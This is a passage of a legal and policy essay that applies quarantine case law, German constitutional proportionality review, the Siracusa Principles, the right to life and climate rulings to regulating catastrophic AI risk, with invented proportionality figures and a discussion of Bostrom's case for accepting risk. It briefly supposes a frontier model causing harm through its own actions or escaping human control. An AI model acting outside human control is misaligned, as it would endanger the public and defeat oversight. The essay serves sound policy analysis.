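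Deferring to experts also makes less sense when the decision is not really technical. A doctor can estimate how many people will die under each policy, but has no special authority to say how many deaths justify closing a border. Labelle Eastaugh makes this point about Taylor's case, where the trial judge called the travel ban a medical decision.

Emergency measures can outlast the emergency. New Brunswick reimposed a lockdown in January 2022, when vaccines and previous infections had made COVID-19 much less deadly. The government said it needed to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed. Labelle Eastaugh concedes that the situation was difficult, but doubts that people would have accepted the same restrictions for an equally dangerous new strain of flu.

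Judges can defer on some questions and not others, as Morrow did when he left the diagnosis to the doctors but examined whether the cordon suited its purpose. Courts should also defer less as time passes. Officials may have to guess in the first weeks of an outbreak, but after a year they should have data, and a court can reasonably expect them to use it. Goldman's review after three weeks is a good model for individual patients, and a court could set a longer interval for a rule that covers a province.

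### What a court would need to review an AI risk

Suppose a state bars companies from training AI models above a certain size, and a developer sues, arguing that safety tests would protect the public equally well. Or suppose a regulator tries to stop a training run, and the developer argues that the run is necessary to find new medicines. A judge in either case could start with Goldman's four questions but would find them much harder to answer than Goldman did.

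| Question | J.S.'s tuberculosis | A frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| How would the harm spread? | Through the air, usually after long contact | Through people who misuse the model, or through the model's own actions |
| How long would the risk last? | Until three sputum tests were negative | As long as anyone could run the model |
| How serious could it be? | Illness or death for those infected | Possibly mass death or extinction |
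| How probable is it? | Fewer than 30 percent of family members living closely with a patient become infected | Researchers disagree widely |

J.S. was an identifiable carrier, but in the AI cases the court might have to decide before the dangerous model exists. Even a finished model differs from a patient because its danger depends on who uses it, what tools they give it and how well the safeguards work. Testers can show that a model has a dangerous ability by getting it to use that ability. If they fail, the model may be harmless, or they may have missed the right method. A negative result is therefore weaker evidence than J.S.'s negative sputum tests would have been.

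Morrow and Goldman would not allow officials to judge people as a class, because each person deserves to be judged on the facts of their own case. A limit on size also treats models as a class, but this doesn't wrong anyone in the way that drawing a cordon by race does. Taylor's case is a closer precedent, since officials there couldn't tell which travelers were dangerous and restricted all of them, with exceptions. A legislature could similarly make an exception for a developer that showed its larger model would be safe. The state would still need evidence that larger models are more dangerous, just as Morrow wanted evidence that Chinese residents were more liable to plague.

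Developers hold much of the evidence about their models. In the quarantine cases, officials had usually done the tests themselves, and the patient's lawyer could cross-examine them. A court reviewing an AI case would need the developer's test results, incident records and internal risk assessments, including the kind of material Anthropic redacted from its February report. It could keep trade secrets and dangerous technical details under seal. It would also need outside experts who could run their own tests.

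J.S.'s case suggests how a court could respond if a developer refuses to disclose its records. Goldman would not force J.S. to give a sputum sample, but he pointed out that refusing might delay J.S.'s release, because without a sample the hospital couldn't tell whether J.S. was still contagious. A court could likewise let a company keep its records private and leave the restriction in place until the company produced them. Companies have a weaker claim to privacy than patients do, so a judge could probably go further and order disclosure.

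The court would also need a list of alternatives. *Enhorn* suggests that a claim of necessity should fail if the developer never considered existing models or narrow AI, or if the government never considered mandatory testing. Judges should not limit the search to alternatives "proposed to me", since a developer has little reason to propose one that would put it out of business.

None of this would settle how much risk is acceptable. An elected legislature is better placed than a court to decide that, but if the law requires only that AI be safe, the judge will end up deciding it, perhaps without saying so.

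Such a case may also be hard to get before a judge, because American federal courts usually require plaintiffs to show a concrete injury that affects them in particular. A regulator with the power to bring cases could avoid this problem for the public in its own country, but not for the farmer in Kenya.

The court would also have to act early enough. Hickox could go out in public because officials would probably have detected a fever before she infected anyone, and they could have isolated her the same day. Monitoring an AI model is an equally effective alternative to stopping it only if the warning comes before the serious harm and someone can still shut the model down. A court can't recall a model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, once the developer has published them.

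## How much evidence of benefit is enough

Acting early usually means acting on weak evidence. In 2003, health officials faced severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a new and often fatal lung disease, before anyone knew exactly how it spread or when patients became infectious. They quarantined tens of thousands of people who felt well, in case some had caught it.

Toronto's health department identified 23,103 contacts who needed quarantine, while 225 residents had SARS, or about 100 contacts per case (Svoboda, Henry and colleagues, 2004, *Public Health Measures to Control the Spread of the Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*). Beijing quarantined about 30,000 people and had 2,521 probable cases, or about 12 people per case, according to the CDC's *Efficiency of Quarantine During an Epidemic of Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*. Taiwan tried to quarantine more than 150,000 people. *Quarantine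 for SARS, Taiwan* (Hsieh, King and colleagues, 2005) reports that only 24 of Taiwan's 480 confirmed SARS patients had been in quarantine.

### Which quarantines helped

Chinese epidemiologists surveyed about 1,000 people who had been in quarantine in one Beijing district and found that 2.3 percent had developed SARS there. All of them had been in contact with a SARS patient. People who had met a patient only before the patient's symptoms began had no detectable risk. Officials had also confined some people by mistake, such as contacts of contacts.

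The CDC concluded that Beijing could have quarantined about 66 percent fewer people, with no loss of effectiveness, by confining only those who had been near someone actively ill. The others could have checked their temperatures every day and isolated if they developed a fever, which is roughly what Maine ended up asking of Kaci Hickox. But the survey was small, so the true risk for people exposed before a patient's symptoms began could have been as high as 2.8 percent, more than the average for everyone surveyed.

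It is harder to estimate how many infections the remaining quarantines prevented. *Quantifying the impact of community quarantine on SARS transmission in Ontario* (Bondy, Russell and colleagues, 2009) compared 65 patients already in quarantine when their symptoms began with 267 who were not. The quarantined patients infected four people in the community and the others infected 52. That is 0.13 fewer infections per patient, or one infection prevented for every 7.5 patients in quarantine. But with so few cases, the most cautious statistical method could not rule out that quarantine had no effect.

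The figure of 7.5 is also easy to misread, because it counts only people who had SARS, and officials could not tell in advance which contacts were infected. If 2.3 percent of contacts were infected, as in Beijing, a city would have to quarantine about 330 contacts to prevent one infection directly, though doing so might also prevent the infections that would have followed from that one.

Hong Kong had a far larger outbreak than Toronto but quarantined only about 1,200 people, according to research by Lesley Jacobs reported in York University's YFile. Someone could take this as evidence that Toronto overreacted, or that Hong Kong should have quarantined more people.

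Richard Schabas, a physician at a hospital near Toronto, objected more to what officials recommended after 2003 than to what they did that year. Toronto's investigators had advised health authorities to expect to quarantine up to 100 contacts per case in future outbreaks. In *Severe Acute Respiratory Syndrome*, Schabas (2004) wrote that trying an unproven measure in a crisis was more defensible than continuing to recommend it once people knew, or should have known, much more about the disease.

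Ontario's official inquiry, the SARS Commission, worried instead that officials had waited too long for proof. SARS infected 375 people in the province, including 169 health workers, and killed 44. The commission's *Recommendations* endorsed a fairly weak form of the precautionary principle, that "reasonable steps to reduce risk should not await scientific certainty." During the outbreak, experts had argued over whether SARS spread through large droplets or through the air, which affected what kind of mask nurses needed. The commission thought hospitals should have protected their staff without waiting for the answer.

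The commission contrasted Ontario with Vancouver General Hospital, where staff treated any undiagnosed respiratory illness with the highest level of precautions and relaxed them as they learned more. Vancouver contained its first case. This suggests that the precautions may have helped, but doctors in British Columbia had also received a warning about a mysterious disease in Asia that Ontario's doctors had not. The commission was also mainly concerned with protecting health workers and detecting cases. A better mask makes a nurse less comfortable, while quarantine deprives a healthy person of freedom for up to two weeks, so weak evidence that justifies the mask may not justify quarantine.

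### Germany's emergency brake

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had to decide how good the evidence for a national curfew needed to be. In April 2021, parliament passed the "federal emergency brake" against COVID-19. It took effect in any city or district where the weekly number of new infections stayed above 100 per 100,000 residents for three days in a row. A household could meet only one other person at a time (plus that person's young children), and people had to stay home between 10 p.m. and 5 a.m. unless they had a reason such as work or an emergency. The rules expired at the end of June.

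The Federal Constitutional Court upheld both rules that November in *Federal pandemic emergency brake I (curfews and contact restrictions)* (2021). It asked whether they were suitable, necessary and appropriate, tests that correspond roughly to effectiveness, necessity and proportionality.

Suitability was the easiest requirement to satisfy. Childress and colleagues require that a measure will probably work, but the German court required only that it could. Parliament did not need conclusive studies, and the judges assessed its forecast by what parliament could have known in April, even if the forecast later proved wrong. The twelve expert bodies that sent the court evidence knew fairly little about where and when people caught the virus, but they agreed that fewer contacts would mean fewer infections.

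In judging necessity, the court considered a milder measure only if it was clearly as effective as the restriction in every respect. Masks and distancing would have infringed rights less, but no reliable evidence showed that they prevented as many infections as not meeting at all. Vaccination could not replace the rules either, since only 6.9 percent of the population had received both doses. This approach makes necessity much easier for a government to prove, because any doubt about how well the alternative works counts against it.

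The court held, however, that when a law seriously interferes with people's rights, lawmakers may not simply resolve every factual doubt against those people. But if the law protects something as important as life, and better knowledge isn't available yet, the judges ask only whether the lawmakers' assessment was tenable. The Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil liberties group, criticized this hands-off review, arguing that a great many things seem justifiable during a pandemic.

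The most useful part of the ruling for other fields is that the longer a measure lasts, the less lawmakers may rely on their original uncertain forecast, provided they could have obtained better evidence. Schabas had made much the same point about SARS. The emergency brake lasted about two months, too short for this limit to matter.

In its summary, *Unsuccessful constitutional complaints regarding curfews and contact restrictions in the Fourth Act* (2021), the Federal Constitutional Court explained that lawmakers have this latitude because parliament, as an elected body, is responsible for settling conflicts between very important interests despite uncertainty. An AI company that makes an uncertain forecast has no electoral mandate.

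### What a model leaves out

On the same day, the court upheld school closures. It recognized for the first time that children have a right to school education, but found the closures justified given what lawmakers knew that April (Federal Constitutional Court, *School closures were permissible on the basis of the information available*, 2021).

Much of what governments knew about school closures came from mathematical models, which simulate how an infection spreads with schools open and with schools closed, and compare the number of cases. Silva, Del Valle and Plank (2025) argue in *Ethical considerations in infectious disease modelling for public health policy* that such models often leave out much of what a government needs to weigh. The models usually estimate infections, hospital admissions and deaths. They tend to omit lost learning, loneliness and missed school meals because these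 are harder to measure, even though they fall most heavily on poor families.

A model that compares only open and closed schools can't show whether closing them was necessary. Silva and colleagues want modelers to include better ventilation, masks, outdoor lessons, and closing restaurants instead of schools. Otherwise, officials may conclude that no milder measure would work even though nobody has tested one.

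A model's end date can matter just as much. Suppose a school closure prevents 1,000 infections by June, but 800 of those people catch the virus in the autumn. The estimated benefit is 1,000 infections prevented if the model stops in June, but only 200 if it runs to December. The harm to children's education may take years to appear. Modelers usually publish an uncertainty range with their results, but it often doesn't account for the possibility that the model itself is wrong.

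Even with a complete model, a government would still have to decide what to value. Zarebski, Tellioglu and colleagues (2025), in *Including frameworks of public health ethics in computational modelling of infectious disease*, simulated vaccination in a city like Melbourne, with residents divided into those under 70 and those 70 or over. They scored each vaccination plan on the total burden of illness, how equally that burden fell on the two groups, and how equally the vaccine's side effects did. They then added the scores using different weights. Changing the weights could change which plan was best, even with the same virus and vaccine.

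### Preventing harm and seeking benefits

Officials who quarantined SARS contacts relied on weak evidence that it would help, as does an AI developer who trains a dangerous model in the hope of curing diseases. Precaution, as public health writers define it, supports only the officials, because they were responding to an existing threat and the developer is creating a new one.

Fischer and Ghelardi (2016), in *The Precautionary Principle, Evidence-Based Medicine, and Decision Theory in Public Health Evaluation*, say that precaution reverses the burden of proof for measures meant to reduce harm. Kriebel, Kim and Greenhalgh (2025), in *Science for Pandemic Preparedness*, quote an international panel that reviewed the response to COVID-19 and wanted health agencies to act by default unless evidence showed that action was unnecessary. Both positions would allow a government to restrict an AI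 model before anyone had proved it dangerous, but neither would justify a developer in releasing a model before anyone had shown it to be safe.

A developer might reply that disease is an existing threat too. About 60 million people die every year, many of them from illnesses that better medicine could treat, so an AI that might find the treatments is also a measure designed to reduce harm. This argument is serious, and it is why doctors sometimes give dying patients experimental drugs. But Fischer and Ghelardi add that people in public health expect such measures not to increase harm. San Francisco's plague vaccine did not meet that expectation, since it could kill people who were already infected, and frontier AI might increase harm on a much larger scale.

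The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralyzing because both acting and not acting carry risks. Applied to AI, a strong version could forbid both a training run and a pause that might delay cures.

The weak version avoids this problem, but it should apply to both sides' evidence. A developer who expects AI to produce cures because it has been improving quickly can't fairly dismiss a catastrophe as speculative when the people who fear it are extrapolating from the same improvement.

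Anyone who acts on weak evidence takes on a duty to improve it. *The Ethical Obligation for Research During Public Health Emergencies* makes this argument about pandemic restrictions, saying that uncertainty strengthens the case for studying a measure officials have already imposed. A government that pauses AI development should therefore pay for research into how dangerous the models are, and a developer that goes ahead should measure whether the promised benefits occur.

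### Demonstrated and projected benefits of AI

Some of AI's benefits no longer depend on forecasts. In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that compared its system MAI-DxO with generalist physicians on simulated cases in which both had to ask questions and order tests before deciding. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the system was right on 83 percent of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for physicians with reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

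The study shows that the system improves diagnosis, but not that it extends lives. For that, hospitals have to adopt the system and real patients have to describe their symptoms to it, and a correct diagnosis helps most when a treatment exists. The benefit is very likely real, but its size is still an estimate.

In mathematics the evidence is more direct, because a correct proof is itself the benefit. The same month, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Later that month, OpenAI released its AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. The refutation came with a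 machine-checked proof (Lance Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026).

All of these systems already exist, so their achievements are mainly a reason to keep using them. Those achievements support building a more dangerous successor only indirectly, by making it more believable that the successor would achieve something greater. The mathematical results do this, but a computer can check a proof, while a new cancer drug needs years of trials in people. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks, which include much of medicine.

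The largest benefits of AI are still projections. Nobody has shown that AI can end most disease, or that it would make other catastrophes less likely, for instance by producing vaccines quickly enough to stop an engineered pandemic. The second benefit is especially uncertain because the same capabilities could help someone start such a pandemic.

### A proportionality calculation

Suppose, with invented figures, that training and releasing a new model has a 1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth, which amounts to 80 million expected deaths. Suppose also that if the model works as hoped, it will prevent 400 million early deaths over the next 20 years, on top of those that existing models would prevent. Whether the project is proportionate then depends on how likely the model is to work as hoped.

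| Chance that the benefit arrives | Expected deaths prevented | Expected deaths from catastrophe | Proportionate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 million | 80 million | Yes |
| 20% | 80 million | 80 million | Break-even |
| 5% | 20 million | 80 million | No |

The model and its risk are the same in every row. Someone impressed by the mathematical results might choose 50 percent, someone who has watched promising drugs fail might choose 5 percent, and they would reach opposite verdicts.

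The break-even chance of success is the expected deaths from catastrophe divided by the number of deaths the model would prevent if it worked. At a 0.1 percent risk of catastrophe, the expected deaths are 8 million, and a 2 percent chance of success is enough to break even. At a 5 percent risk, the expected deaths are 400 million, and the project breaks even only if success is certain. A speculative benefit can therefore justify a very small risk, but a developer needs stronger evidence of a larger benefit as the risk grows.

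The same method works when the benefit is avoiding another catastrophe. If there is a 5 percent chance that something other than AI will kill everyone, and the model might halve it, success would remove 2.5 percentage points of risk. The model would need a 40 percent chance of succeeding to offset the 1 percent risk it adds.

These sums count extinction as eight billion separate deaths. Many people think it would be worse, because it would also prevent every future generation from living. Counting future generations would raise the break-even chance for the cures, perhaps enormously. The sums also leave out consent and whether the people who bear the risk would get the medicines.

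### Bostrom's case for accepting large risks

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to popularize the idea that AI could cause extinction, has since made the best case for accepting a high risk of it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he considers only the interests of people alive now. He treats aging as a fatal condition that everyone has, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for it.

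People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence led to medicine that kept everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 years. A gamble between 1,400 years and immediate death raises life expectancy if the chance of survival times 1,400 is more than 40. On these assumptions, the gamble is worth taking at any risk of catastrophe below about 97 percent.

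That figure holds only if avoiding the catastrophe guarantees the medicine. If there is only a 1 percent chance of the medicine, and people otherwise live their usual 40 years, the highest acceptable risk falls to about 25 percent. With a 0.1 percent chance, it falls to about 3 percent. A low enough chance of the medicine would still reverse the verdict, but the promised benefit is so large that the chance would have to be extremely low. At the 1 percent risk in the table, the developer needed a 20 percent chance of success, but by Bostrom's reasoning a chance of about 1 in 3,400 would be enough.

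This is also the argument's main weakness as a test of proportionality. Nobody has the evidence to tell a 1-in-3,400 chance from a 1-in-34,000 chance, and a developer whose forecast looks too doubtful can always compensate by promising a larger benefit. The German court's approach partly solves this by requiring a forecast to have a sufficiently reliable basis before anyone weighs it, so a purely imagined benefit would not count, however large. But a strict version of that rule would go too far, because it would also exclude catastrophes that have never happened.

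Bostrom also considers whether waiting would make superintelligence safer, so his conclusion is less reckless than it would seem from the 97 percent figure. Under many assumptions, he favors building the system quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment.

A short delay can pass his test. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent today, the medicine is certain to follow if everyone survives, and five years of safety research would halve the risk. Going ahead now gives an average life expectancy of 1,260 years. About 4 percent of people would die during a five-year wait, but the average would still rise to about 1,280. If halving the risk took ten years, about 8 percent would die first and the average would fall to roughly 1,230. Even someone who cares only about people alive today should want the five-year delay, though not the ten-year one.

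The average obscures a disagreement between those people. An 80-year-old woman has few years to lose in a catastrophe and may not survive the wait, so she could reasonably want to go ahead now. A five-year-old has most of a lifetime to lose and has time to wait, so the child's parents could reasonably refuse. A surgeon can respect both decisions by operating on one patient and not the other, but a developer who went ahead with superintelligence would impose the same risk on both.

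## Human rights limits on states and their duty to protect life

Human rights law gives each person, whether a child or an 80-year-old, their own claims against their government. It limits how far the government may restrict their freedom, even to keep them safe, and requires the government to protect their lives. A government could therefore break the law by restricting people too much in response to AI risk, or by ignoring a serious danger from AI.

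The main treaty is the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which more than 170 countries have joined. It lets governments restrict some rights through limitations and derogations. A government may impose a limitation, such as a ban on entering a contaminated area, at any time for a reason the Covenant allows. A derogation suspends some of the government's duties under the Covenant during an emergency that threatens the life of the nation.

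### What the Siracusa Principles require

Governments have often declared martial law or a state of emergency as a pretext for repression. Thirty-one experts in international law met in Siracusa, Italy, in the spring of 1984 to work out what the Covenant's clauses on limitation and derogation allow, according to the International Commission of Jurists' *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1984). The Commission, a nongovernmental group of judges and lawyers, co-sponsored the meeting.

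The Siracusa Principles are not a treaty. Friedman and Gostin (2023) write in *Human Rights Principles in Public Health Emergencies* that the UN Economic and Social Council adopted them, but the catalog entry for the United Nations' *Note verbale dated 84/08/24 from the Permanent Representative of the Netherlands* (1984) records only that the Netherlands sent them to the Secretary-General and that the UN published them. They have still become influential, and courts have drawn on them, as has the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights.

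Under the UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985), a necessary limitation on a right must rest on a ground that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights recognizes for that right, respond to a pressing public or social need, pursue a legitimate aim and be proportionate to that aim (principle 10). The state may use "no more restrictive means than are required" for its purpose (principle 11) and has to justify the limitation (principle 12). "Necessary" is broader here than in Childress and colleagues' framework, where proportionality is a separate condition.

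A government may limit rights for public health only to deal with a serious threat, and the measure must aim specifically at preventing disease or injury or at caring for the sick. Friedman and Gostin report that Zambia and other countries banned political protests under the guise of controlling COVID-19. A ban whose real aim is to silence the opposition fails this test, even though smaller crowds may well have meant fewer infections.

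*Public Health, Technology, and Human Rights* (Carnovale and Louisy, 2021) describes how researchers at Oxford used the Siracusa Principles to judge contact-tracing apps. An app needed evidence that it improved health, a realistic date for disposing of the data, and a benefit that justified its drawbacks. It also had to be the least harmful option available. Some apps recorded users' movements by GPS so that contact tracers could see them. Others used Bluetooth to warn people who had been near an infected user, and gave officials much less information. In one estimate, 6.1 percent of the people warned by Britain's app later tested positive, close to the 7.3 percent for manual contact tracing. This suggests that an app can find people at risk of infection without recording everyone's movements, though most countries' apps had too few users to achieve much.

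### Stricter rules for emergencies

A derogation is much harder to justify. The government must face an exceptional danger that is actual or imminent, affects the whole population, and threatens people's physical safety, the country's independence or territory, or the institutions that protect rights. Economic difficulties alone are not enough. The government must also officially proclaim the emergency, immediately notify the other countries in the treaty, and end the measures as soon as it can.

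Each emergency measure must be strictly necessary, and a government may not use one if a limit on rights permitted in normal times would have dealt with the threat. This applies the least restrictive alternative to the choice between normal law and emergency powers. Under Siracusa Principle 54, a government also may not impose a measure "merely because of an apprehension of potential danger." No emergency allows a government to suspend certain rights, including the right to life and freedom from torture, slavery, and medical or scientific experiments without free consent.

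These rules are rightly strict, because if a government could suspend rights over a danger it merely feared, it could always find a danger to justify doing so.

COVID-19 exposed large gaps in the Siracusa Principles. Gostin helped draft them, but he and Friedman now think they were too narrow and too general for a health crisis. For example, they cover civil and political rights but not people's need for food, income and medicine during a lockdown. Governments that violated the Principles faced almost no consequences. More than 150 people contributed to the International Commission of Jurists' *Principles and Guidelines on Human Rights and Public Health Emergencies* (2023), a newer text that, like the Siracusa Principles, is not binding.

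The 2023 Principles give governments more room to act under uncertainty. If a risk assessment is inconclusive, a government may still take precautions against serious harm to life or health, but it must choose the least restrictive one that gives an appropriate level of protection. It must also involve the public, publish its reasons and keep reviewing the evidence. If a less restrictive alternative becomes available, the government must lift the original measure.

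This rule accepts weaker evidence but does not clearly allow earlier action, because its heading refers to "an imminent public health threat." It also covers only emergencies that involve an illness or medical condition. A pandemic engineered using AI would qualify, but a loss of control over an AI system probably would not. The drafters did want governments to work on prevention continuously, before any emergency, and to regulate private companies as part of that work.

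### A duty to protect life before anyone dies

The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36*, adopted in 2018, interprets the right to life. Governments must not kill people arbitrarily, and must also protect them from "reasonably foreseeable threats," including threats from private companies. A government can violate the right by leaving people exposed to a risk, even if nobody dies.

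The committee asks only for reasonable measures that do not place a disproportionate burden on the government. Its examples of threats to life include pollution, traffic accidents, and diseases such as AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria. Governments should act against those diseases too, so the duty to protect life can also count against an AI rule that would delay a treatment.

The UN Human Rights Committee is strictest about weapons of mass destruction. It considers the threat or use of these weapons, especially nuclear weapons, incompatible with respect for the right to life. Governments must not develop, test or stockpile them, and must keep private groups from acquiring them, all in accordance with their international obligations. In a 1984 comment, the committee had already counted the design and possession of nuclear weapons among the greatest threats to the right to life. It therefore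 objects to creating the danger as well as to using the weapons, though the countries that have nuclear weapons have kept them.

Most uses of frontier AI are harmless or helpful, so it is not a weapon of mass destruction in this sense. But the duty to keep such weapons away from private groups could still apply to it. If a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, a government that let anyone download the model could hardly claim to have taken "all necessary measures" against proliferation. This duty is probably the firmest basis in the Covenant for regulating catastrophic AI risk, because it does not depend on whether AI might escape human control.

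### What the climate rulings add

A duty to protect people is vague until a court decides what it requires of a government. In *KlimaSeniorinnen v. Switzerland* (2024), an association of older Swiss women argued that their government was doing too little about climate change, and the European Court of Human Rights agreed. Columbia Law School's *Historic and Unprecedented* (2024) explains that the court based the duty to act on the right to private and family life, not the right to life. The Council of Europe's *Three climate change rulings from the European Court of Human Rights* (2024) adds that Switzerland had also violated the right of access to a court.

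The judges allowed Switzerland some freedom to choose its methods but found that it had exceeded it. Switzerland had not set a carbon budget or any other numerical limit on national emissions, and it had missed its earlier targets, according to the judgment as quoted in Jean Monnet Saar's *Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v. Switzerland*.

The court also rejected the argument that a country is excused because its emissions are only a small part of the world's total. AI developers make the same kind of argument about their own share of the risk. A government could respond with a risk budget, deciding how much risk all developers together may impose and dividing it among them. This would be difficult because a 1 percent chance of catastrophe is much harder to measure than a tonne of carbon dioxide.

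In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, gave an advisory opinion on climate change that applied beyond Europe. The court concluded that countries must use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a country may be responsible if it fails to regulate private companies' emissions. The opinion is not binding, but other courts can rely on its reasoning.

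Even a binding judgment can take years to change what a government does. The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance with the court's judgments, asked Switzerland for another report in 2026 because the country still had not done enough, according to International IDEA's *KlimaSeniorinnen v Switzerland (European Court of Human Rights, 2024)*.

The evidence for climate change was also much stronger than it is for an AI catastrophe. The law firm Dentons notes that the European judges found sufficient evidence that climate change existed and seriously threatened human rights, and that governments knew about it and could act.

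### The argument that states must regulate AI

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already requires governments to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. Their argument has five premises:

1. The chance that AI will cause human extinction is uncertain but not zero.
2. The precautionary principle is part of international law where harm might be serious or irreversible.
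3. The principle covers dangerous technologies as well as the environment, and it obliges governments to act instead of merely allowing them to.
4. The right to life includes a duty to protect people from grave threats, even uncertain or distant ones.
5. This duty covers threats from private companies and threats to people in other countries.

They conclude that governments must keep assessing the risk and pass laws on matters such as licensing, security and supervision. They leave open which rules would be enough.

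The precautionary principle is the most disputed part of the argument. Many environmental treaties include it, and in 2011 the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea held that governments fail in their duty of care if they disregard plausible signs of risk. But Druzin and colleagues also cite authorities who disagree with them. A World Trade Organization panel noted in 2006 that lawyers still disagreed about whether the principle was a general rule of international law, and the legal scholar Arie Trouwborst concluded in 2007 that it applied only to the environment. Other lawyers think it permits governments to regulate but does not oblige them to. On that reading, a government could use the principle to defend an AI law, but nobody could use it to force a government to pass one.

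Some critics think precaution is bad policy for AI, whatever its legal status. John McGinnis argues that governments should wait until they know more, because AI's benefits are certain and its existential risk is not. Waiting to learn more fails if the first catastrophe is human extinction. Druzin and colleagues reply that even Cass Sunstein, whose criticism of precaution McGinnis cites, makes an exception for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Sunstein still wants governments to choose the least costly way of reducing such a danger, which is close to a necessity test.

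Courts have also been cautious about uncertain threats to life. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the authorities knew, or should have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to a particular person. Druzin and colleagues answer that judges use a broader test for dangers to society. In cases about a waste site and a reservoir, for example, the court held that governments must regulate dangerous activities before anything goes wrong. But engineers understand how waste sites explode and reservoirs flood, and nobody has comparable experience of an AI catastrophe.

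*Billy v. Australia* (2022) only partly supports a duty to protect people from future dangers. The UN Human Rights Committee considered a threat that rising seas would pose to islanders in 10 to 15 years, so it can hear claims about dangers that are not immediate. However, it found no violation of the right to life, partly because Australia still had time to protect the islanders. A government could make the same defense about AI, but the defense would be weak if a loss of control might come without warning.

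Claims from abroad are even harder to win. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights has said that a country can be responsible for damage abroad caused by activities on its territory. But on the day of the Swiss ruling, the European court rejected a climate case that young people in Portugal had brought against 32 other countries, because the young people were outside those countries' jurisdiction. The farmer in Kenya would probably lose for the same reason if she sued Britain over an AI laboratory in London.

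Druzin and colleagues also argue that no benefit could be proportionate to human extinction. That is true of extinction itself, but a government has to judge the risk, which also depends on how likely extinction is. For example, a one-in-a-billion chance of causing extinction would not make a cancer treatment unlawful.

Part of the duty still applies despite these objections. Developers publish assessments of how their models could help with weapons and cyberattacks, so governments can hardly call those threats unforeseeable. Governments therefore have good legal reasons to investigate the threats and require reasonable safeguards. Judges would need better evidence, or more willingness to rely on precaution, to recognize a duty to pause AI because it might cause extinction.

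### Acting before the danger is near

A government that waits until an AI catastrophe is imminent may act too late to prevent it. Small island countries had the same worry about climate change in 1991, when Vanuatu's ambassador told negotiators, "The proof, we fear, will kill us."

Governments rarely need emergency powers to regulate AI. An ordinary limitation on a right requires a pressing need, which can exist long before a danger is imminent. Many AI rules do not limit a Covenant right at all, because the Covenant protects individuals, not companies, and contains no right to property or to run a business. A developer could invoke other laws, such as the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects companies' property.

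| Measure | Covenant rights it might limit | Is an ordinary limitation enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Tests or a license for the largest models | Usually none | The government does not need one |
| Ban on publishing a dangerous model's weights | Freedom of expression | Probably, if milder safeguards would not work |
| Monitoring of every user's conversations | Privacy and freedom of expression | Probably not, if targeted monitoring would work |
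| National internet shutdown to contain an AI system | Freedom of expression, among others | Perhaps not, but the danger would probably be actual or imminent by then |

If a government wanted to ban the publication of AI model weights, protecting other people's rights would be a more promising ground than national security, since the ban would be meant to save their lives. The Siracusa Principles limit the national security ground to force, or the threat of force, against the nation, which fits an attack by a hostile army better than a laboratory accident.

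A state's duty to protect life does conflict with human rights limits when the government wants to take severe measures early. To enforce a pause on AI development, for example, it might want to search homes for computer chips. It could not use emergency powers while the danger was only potential, and it could not justify the searches as an ordinary limitation on rights if inspecting large data centers worked equally well. That seems right as long as dangerous models need large data centers. If people could train such models at home, inspecting data centers would no longer be as effective, and the government would have to argue that searching homes was proportionate, on evidence that might still be weak.

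The emergency rules are also a reason to pass ordinary laws early, because a government that licenses AI developers now is less likely to need an internet shutdown later.

### What companies owe

Human rights treaties do not bind companies directly. Druzin and colleagues accept that private developers have no duty under international human rights law to guard against an AI catastrophe. Under the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights (2011), companies should avoid contributing to harm and should prevent or reduce harm linked to their operations, but following the principles is voluntary. The 2023 Principles give businesses a "duty to respect human rights" in a public health emergency, including the rights of people abroad, but they are not legally binding either.

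Governments can turn these expectations into law, and *General comment No. 36* says they must when a company on their territory has a direct and reasonably foreseeable effect on lives abroad. On that view, the United States owes the farmer in Kenya some protection from American AI companies, but she could not easily enforce that duty. The United States has ratified the Covenant but does not let individuals complain to the committee, and it has long denied that the treaty applies outside its territory. China has signed the Covenant but never ratified it.

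People in Britain have a better chance because they can take their own government to the European Court of Human Rights. They could argue that the government has failed to regulate a laboratory such as Google DeepMind, which is based in London. If they won, the judgment would bind the government but not the company, which would have to change its conduct only once Britain changed its rules.

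## The duty to minimize risk in research on people

Medical researchers, unlike AI companies, already have a direct duty to choose the less dangerous way of getting a result. The duty goes back to 1947, when American judges at Nuremberg convicted Nazi doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The judgment set out ten principles, now known as *The Nuremberg Code*. One is that an experiment should produce results for the good of society that are "unprocurable by other methods or means of study." Another requires the person's voluntary consent and makes everyone who starts, directs or takes part in the experiment responsible for the quality of that consent.

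"Unprocurable" means that the experiment must be necessary to obtain the knowledge. Even a researcher with a good question and willing volunteers must give up the experiment if existing medical records could answer the question.

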